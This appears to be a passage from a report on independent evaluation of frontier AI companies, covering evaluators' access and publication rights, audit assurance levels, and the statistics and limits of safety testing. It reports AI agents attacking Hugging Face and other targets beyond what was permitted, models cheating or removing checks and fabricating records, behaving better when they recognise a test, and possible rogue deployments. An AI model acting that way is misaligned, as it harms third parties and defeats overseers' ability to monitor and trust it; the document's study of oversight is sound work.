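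## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see, find and publish?

By the time OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni, outside evaluators had been working with AI companies for more than three years. METR, then part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023. It later asked people not to describe those tests as audits. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect a release. OpenAI did not let METR fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

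Companies have shown evaluators far more since then, and evaluators have gained more control over what they publish. But nearly all of this access still depends on a company's consent. As of late September 2026, METR listed 22 risk assessments, 19 of them done in partnership with the developers. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. The list shows no assessments for nearly 17 months between the first tests and METR's assessment of GPT-4o in August 2024.

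### Tests before release

Most of METR's assessments have tested individual models. For o3, a 2025 model, OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions and launch candidates. METR had not received launch candidates for GPT-4. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the o3 testers included the British and American government institutes now called AISI and CAISI, as well as METR, Apollo Research and the company Pattern Labs.

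OpenAI said that it reported the testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI chooses which findings to include. AISI also publishes findings under its own name, including one that Astra attacked targets outside a simulated exercise. A government institute has no products to sell and doesn't need OpenAI's business, but both institutes tested o3 early because OpenAI had granted them access.

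When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual guardrails, the model's full chain of thought, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Apollo, which also evaluated the model, could not see its chain of thought. METR began to measure how long a task the model could complete, but cautioned that the result depended heavily on judgement calls in its own analysis.

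METR was less free to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post because METR had seen sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least allow for it. Lawyers can reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team's usual job is to protect the company's reputation, and readers could not tell what, if anything, it had changed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust in the company's own evaluations as one purpose of bringing in outsiders, but the public has much less reason for that trust when an evaluator needs the company's permission to report.

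METR had somewhat more control when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The test examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR said its summary did not assess the model's alignment.

### Checking Anthropic's reasoning

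METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Reviewers judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, so they need access to internal documents and staff more than to the model. A pre-release test, by contrast, produces new evidence about the model.

METR (2025) published its first review of this kind in October 2025, assessing Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR knew what the public would not see. METR also received written answers to its questions, interviewed key employees and read an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The internal review was especially useful because METR could compare its own criticisms with those of people who knew the systems better. But nearly all of this material came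 from Anthropic, and METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, although it thought several steps of the argument were weak. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss misbehaviour if the model recognised that it was being tested. METR already knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected more.

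METR was more critical in May. It did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the claim in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about use of the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely.

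METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but a survey this weak might have been just as reassuring about a more dangerous model, so the criticism matters more for Anthropic's later models than for the one METR reviewed.

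The timing of these reviews also limits their use. In May, METR relied partly on evidence that had appeared since the release. In March, it said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to use such evidence to judge the size of the risk, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model.

METR's way of handling corrections is worth copying. It published two versions of each review, one of Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. It recommends the first, so readers can see what was wrong before METR pointed it out. An appendix to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists confidential evidence that METR carried over from its previous review, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the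 public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

By 5 November, METR had also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It has helped test the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found weaknesses at both companies.

METR lists no comparable review of another company's risk report, although in 2025 it advised OpenAI on safety experiments for an open model, gpt-oss. Anthropic has therefore received more detailed public criticism of its reasoning than its rivals have, largely because it asked for such criticism.

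### Four companies in one report

METR next examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR did not tie the work to any product release. This made it more useful for judging internal deployment, because a company can use a model for months before the public hears of it.

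METR investigated whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

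The attack on Hugging Face came less than two months after METR published this. OpenAI had started those agents itself, for a test, so they were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But they acted well beyond what OpenAI had permitted.

METR wrote a private report for each company and could make public only the confidential facts that the company approved. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. This arrangement gave METR more independence, but it did not carry over to METR's other work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, it again needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

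To get companies to take part, METR also agreed not to tell the public if one left the project before approving the use of its confidential information. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started and left. If the company with the most worrying results is the most likely to leave, a report on the rest will make the industry look safer than it is. The option to leave could also have influenced how METR dealt with the companies that stayed, since each could withdraw if it disliked the direction of the work.

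Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential facts. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that readers had lost some interesting supporting detail without being told.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This may have done no harm, since any careful writer cuts weak claims, but METR doesn't indicate whether it was equally strict with weak claims that flattered the companies. It also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, although a business choosing an AI supplier would want to know which of the four had the worst controls.

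METR said openly that the reason was its dependence on good relationships with the companies. One commenter on the report concluded that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in May 2026. By October the companies needed evaluators more, because OpenAI and Anthropic had lost control of their own tests and several developers had promised the White House to accept independent assessment.

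### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack: two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report from incomplete records.

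METR published the results on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, which suggests that the test had given them a reason to attack.

The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). He also thought the field lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. Mother Jones fairly concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". The investigators themselves called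 it "brief" and acknowledged that AI agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Longer access would have let people check more of the agents' work, though probably not all of it.

OpenAI redacted confidential information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

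They also admitted that worry about deterring other companies from calling in outsiders after an accident had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The worry is reasonable, because a developer with no obligation to invite investigators can decline next time. But an investigation is less useful if the investigator softens the report to get invited back. Readers can't tell how much the report changed, because they have only the final version.

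By October METR was also investigating the cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations during tests.

### Who approves the text?

In September, Amodei and Altman each promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI also published four priority areas and seven principles, one of which gives a company time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules, because publishing that doesn't help an attacker.

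Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with a company they assess.

The negotiations went less smoothly than the public statements suggested. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed.

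Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed, though, that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

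A company's power to redact confidential information can be nearly as strong as a veto over publication, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential at first. Reuters saw one contract that could stop an evaluator from including confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Either "confidential" needs a narrow definition, or the evaluator needs a way to tell readers when the company overuses the label.

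The companies' main worry was that an evaluator's staff might carry trade secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is sitting beside them. And if the ban on working at two companies applied to whole organisations and not just to individuals, it would be harder to compare the companies' practices.

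Some secrets are also directly relevant to safety. Suppose a company changed a model's design so that the model did more of its reasoning without writing it down. The company would regard the design as valuable intellectual property, while an evaluator would want to warn the public that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become less effective.

On 14 October METR published a proposal for how companies should handle such assessments. METR asked them to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones reported that, for experiments on unreleased models, METR thought evaluators should ideally get roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as the company's own researchers doing similar work. That would cover the code for training models and the tools for running simulations.

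### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed.

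Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks, although METR has none of a regulator's powers.

This meets most of what METR asked for. The biggest exception is model architecture, for the reason above. METR could still infer a good deal from a model's behaviour, and it could tell the public if the exclusion kept it from judging something important.

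METR is the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the second level receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval and contest redactions. Those at the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

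The evaluators who see the fewest secrets have the least freedom to publish. A fear of leaks can't fully explain this, since they have less to leak. Anthropic says it restricts new evaluators more because they are still learning how its models work and building a working relationship with the company. Anthropic may be best placed to catch inexperienced evaluators' mistakes, but it could correct them by commenting on a draft, without a right to block the report. Evaluators who hope to be promoted to the next level also have an incentive to keep Anthropic happy.

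In September, a month before the METR announcement, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work is to include testing models, simulating attacks and assessing whether models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic said at the time that it was still settling Faculty's access and reporting rights. In October it said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited rights.

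Accenture's independence is also open to question because it does business with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, while METR takes no payment for its assessments. Accenture could lose business if it embarrasses Anthropic, and the signatories of the open letter objected to this kind of tie. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. By that standard, Faculty would need at least the publication rights that METR has, because readers have more reason to doubt it.

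### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. The terms vary a great deal. The table compares them with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Staff interviews | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
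| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Unclear | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | No veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert human control | Four months | Approved staff | Confidential information | Two reports; limits on using what staff say |
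| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential information | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Researchers who can provide context | Non-public information | Released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | After redaction |

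Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo plans one report on whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and another on the remaining claims in OpenAI's argument. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions and other limits affected its work.

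A separate rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

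Attestation protects OpenAI from a misremembered or malicious remark, and a public refusal would have some downside. But an employee with bad news may never tell Apollo. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who wanted to report something management was hiding would have to let management know. The October dismissals have given staff a further reason to be careful.

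Transluce, which will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The six-week pilot begins in early December. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with many transcripts from earlier training and testing and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to provide. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That should discourage OpenAI from refusing reasonable requests.

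However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, and OpenAI's agents did their worst damage during internal testing. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This could make the committee a much better check, because it would no longer rely only on OpenAI's staff for information. The public would still have to trust the committee to act on the findings.

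METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can study versions of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but had not settled its scope.

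Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It is closer to consulting than to an audit, but it could still make OpenAI's models safer. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

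### Did OpenAI give "employee-like access"?

In September, Altman had pledged "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She wanted evaluators to interview staff freely because staff can point out what an outsider has missed. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

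Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four evaluators good choices, but he adds the more basic objection that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. Apollo and Transluce will come close in places, because they will examine OpenAI's safety arguments and tests. But neither has the job of finding out whether, for example, managers overruled the Safety Advisory Group. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices.

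OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, including those that matter most for checking its safety claims.

That reply is a good argument for starting with pilots, but a weak answer to the charge that OpenAI broke a promise. Anthropic had no agreed standards to follow either, yet a month before OpenAI announced its agreements, it gave six METR employees roughly the access Altman had described. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, but the accord asks for independent assessment without specifying how companies should conduct it, so OpenAI could well satisfy it while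 falling short of Altman's pledge.

A company that lets strangers into its most sensitive systems has to vet them, so Mother Jones asks too much when it objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some evaluators' teams. Evaluators can have security problems too. Earlier in the year, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Vetting would threaten evaluators' independence if OpenAI used it to keep out its critics. OpenAI could let outsiders check for that, without exposing secrets, by publishing how many people it rejected and its reasons in general terms.

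OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

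## What would it take to verify a safety claim without trusting the company?

Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic see far more than they did in 2023, but they still take a lot on trust. How much of it they could verify instead depends on what the company claims.

A company might claim that its safety committee reviewed a model before release. This is a claim about process, and an outsider could settle it with dated records, the committee's minutes and private interviews. This would require access to the company but no new science. The main difficulty is that the company could withhold records or write them afterwards.

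Suppose a company claims that its model helps with fewer than one in 1,000 requests for malicious code. An outsider can check this by running enough tests, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as help and that the tested model is the one on sale. The result holds only for requests like those in the test.

The claim that a model is aligned covers its behaviour in situations nobody has tested, including those where it believes nobody is watching. One serious counterexample can refute this claim, but nobody, including the company, can currently establish it. An outsider could repeat OpenAI's count of serious flags in its simulation of coding work, but OpenAI also calls Astra "better aligned", which is a conclusion about behaviour far beyond that simulation.

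### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them, while at the highest they assume the company may be trying hard to deceive them.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
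|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
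| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware, with inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI now, because evaluators had already shown in pilots that they could carry out audits at this level. They want AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. An AAL-2 auditor would rely mainly on evidence it gathered itself, and would examine the company's practices as well as its models. This should expose carelessness or selective reporting of favourable test results, but probably not sophisticated fraud.

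In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They don't propose requiring AAL-3 or AAL-4 yet, and they warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting.

AAL-1 is a modest standard, but Apollo's three days and SecureBio's four working days with Astra were too short to meet even that. METR's interviews and internal access at Anthropic are closer to AAL-2. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became mandatory. The levels are still useful because they make an audit's assumptions explicit, so readers can judge them.

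### Is all internal use monitored?

Suppose a company claims that it monitors all internal use of a model. At AAL-1, the auditor would get a written statement and a description of the monitoring system, and could interview a few key staff. The auditor could then report that the documents describe complete monitoring and that nothing it saw contradicted them, but it would probably not find out if one team were running a copy of the model outside the system.

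An AAL-2 auditor could sample sessions from the company's logs and check that the monitor had processed each one. It could also ask engineers in several departments whether anyone had an exemption. These checks would probably expose a widely used tool that bypassed the monitor, but they would miss a service that kept no logs and that the company wanted to hide.

At AAL-3, the auditor would try to account for all the company's computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's chips worked for 100 million hours in a month, and that monitored sessions, training and other known jobs account for 99 million of them. If one copy of the model needs eight chips, the remaining million hours could run about 170 copies all month. The auditor would have an upper limit on unmonitored use, but it would be too high to be very reassuring.

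An AAL-4 auditor would rely on chips that can prove which software they ran, logs that reveal tampering, and unannounced inspections, rather than on the company's own figures for chip use. It would also take some chips apart to look for modifications, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting computing power that the company had left out of its figures.

Even then, the auditor would know only that the monitor was running. The auditor would still have to test whether it catches a misbehaving model.

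### How much do clean tests prove?

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would still produce about 3,000 failures.

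If a large number of tests, *n*, all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to a failure rate of one in a billion, which would take three billion runs without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a flawed model would pass without a single failure:

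| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520 items, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Tests of this size are good at catching common failures. But a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is free of a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, because a model with that flaw would nearly always pass.

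Real test sets are also weaker than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on the same idea. If prompts come in families of *m* and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, Kaur's approximation for the effective number of tests is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

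The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks.

Skilled testers can get much more evidence from each attempt. Suppose a team of experts can make a dangerous model misbehave 90% of the time and an acceptable model 10% of the time. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a model fails once in 1,000 uses or half as often. These percentages are illustrative. To learn its real success rate, a team would have to practise on a model known to be dangerous,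 and Kaur notes that companies often build such models but hardly ever report how often testers succeed against them.

A company can fix the failures it has seen, but it also needs to know how likely new kinds are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a running upper bound on the chance that the next use will reveal a new kind of failure. The tester can check the bound after every test and stop when it is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking it and stops when the result is convenient, which a company with a launch date may be tempted to do. The basic method assumes that the test inputs come from real use, although an extension handles some known differences. The method also counts every new kind of failure equally, so a low bound could still leave room for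 a catastrophic one.

### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound then rises from 0.3% to 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises all 1,000, the tests put no limit on its failure rate in real use, and three million more tests that it also recognises wouldn't help. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know how many tests the model recognised.

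Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

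A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

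The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct or incorrect purpose shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

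A newer model may behave better when told it is being tested, which is the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post by peralice on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's supposed purpose matters more than the mere fact of a test.

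Test results can therefore be wrong in either direction, and a company can't correct for the error without knowing its size. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

More realistic tests help for a while. But Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of models is better at spotting artificial data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, even when the test replays real conversations. OpenAI also monitors real use, which avoids this problem but reveals failures only after they happen. It also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures, and they have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. This kind of search can show that a model is capable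 of a failure, but not how often it would happen in real use.

### Looking inside the model

A safe model can give exactly the same answers as one that behaves well only when it suspects a test, so an evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell the two models apart. This is one reason to want access to a model's internals. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, give others, drawing on work by Stephen Casper and colleagues. With that access, an evaluator can automate the search for inputs that defeat the safeguards and run more powerful tests than questions and answers allow.

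Knowing what was in the training data also helps outsiders interpret a model's behavior. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers by writing code that drew a unicorn. This is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings. Similarly, a model that refuses a dangerous request might have learned to refuse only that wording.

Internal access may also help evaluators deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* describes earlier experiments in which researchers found signals inside models that corresponded to this awareness. When they strengthened or suppressed the signals, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. An outside evaluator with the same access could suppress the signal and see whether the model began to misbehave. That would be much better evidence than another thousand harmless answers,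 though a model might represent its awareness of the test in a way that researchers had not found.

Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internals. Even at AAL-3, where auditors can inspect everything, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to remain uncertain whether the best alignment techniques have undiscovered weaknesses.

### Keeping secrets on both sides

Companies want to keep a model's internals from rivals and attackers, and evaluators want to keep their test questions from companies. If a company sees the questions, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and they are no longer a good test. Some questions about weapons or hacking are also dangerous in themselves.

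Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where the company and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep secret. They argue that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy, since a company that runs the model on its own servers can record every question the evaluator asks.

The company might also let evaluators test one version of a model and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about its design. Evaluators would still need to check that the number was genuine, which they could do with a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model.

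A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that could run the company's model on the evaluator's questions without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software called PySyft on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, so outsiders would not need to trust an auditor either. Brundage and colleagues say these proofs need to become much more efficient before they are practical at scale.

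In the meantime, companies can use simpler methods that already work in other industries. They can vet auditors, have them work on site and divide the most sensitive information among several teams. Company lawyers do something similar during mergers, when a separate "clean team" examines a rival's confidential records.

### Accounting for training

Even an auditor with complete access to one model can't be sure that the company has no others. Compute accounting could help by tracking what all the company's chips were doing. "Proof of training" techniques would let a developer show that a given model came from a given training run. The two methods together could rule out a large secret training run, or at least put an upper limit on its size. Compute accounting could also have settled whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the 20% of compute it had promised.

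These techniques are much better at finding large projects than small changes. Switching off a safety feature takes hardly any computing power, and an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want rewards for whistleblowers. Even a perfect record of how a company trained a model would not prove that the training had made it aligned.

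### Who has to prove what

The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. If critics have to show that the model is dangerous, they have no failures to cite, and the company can release it. If the company has to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, it needs about 3 million tests and can't release the model yet.

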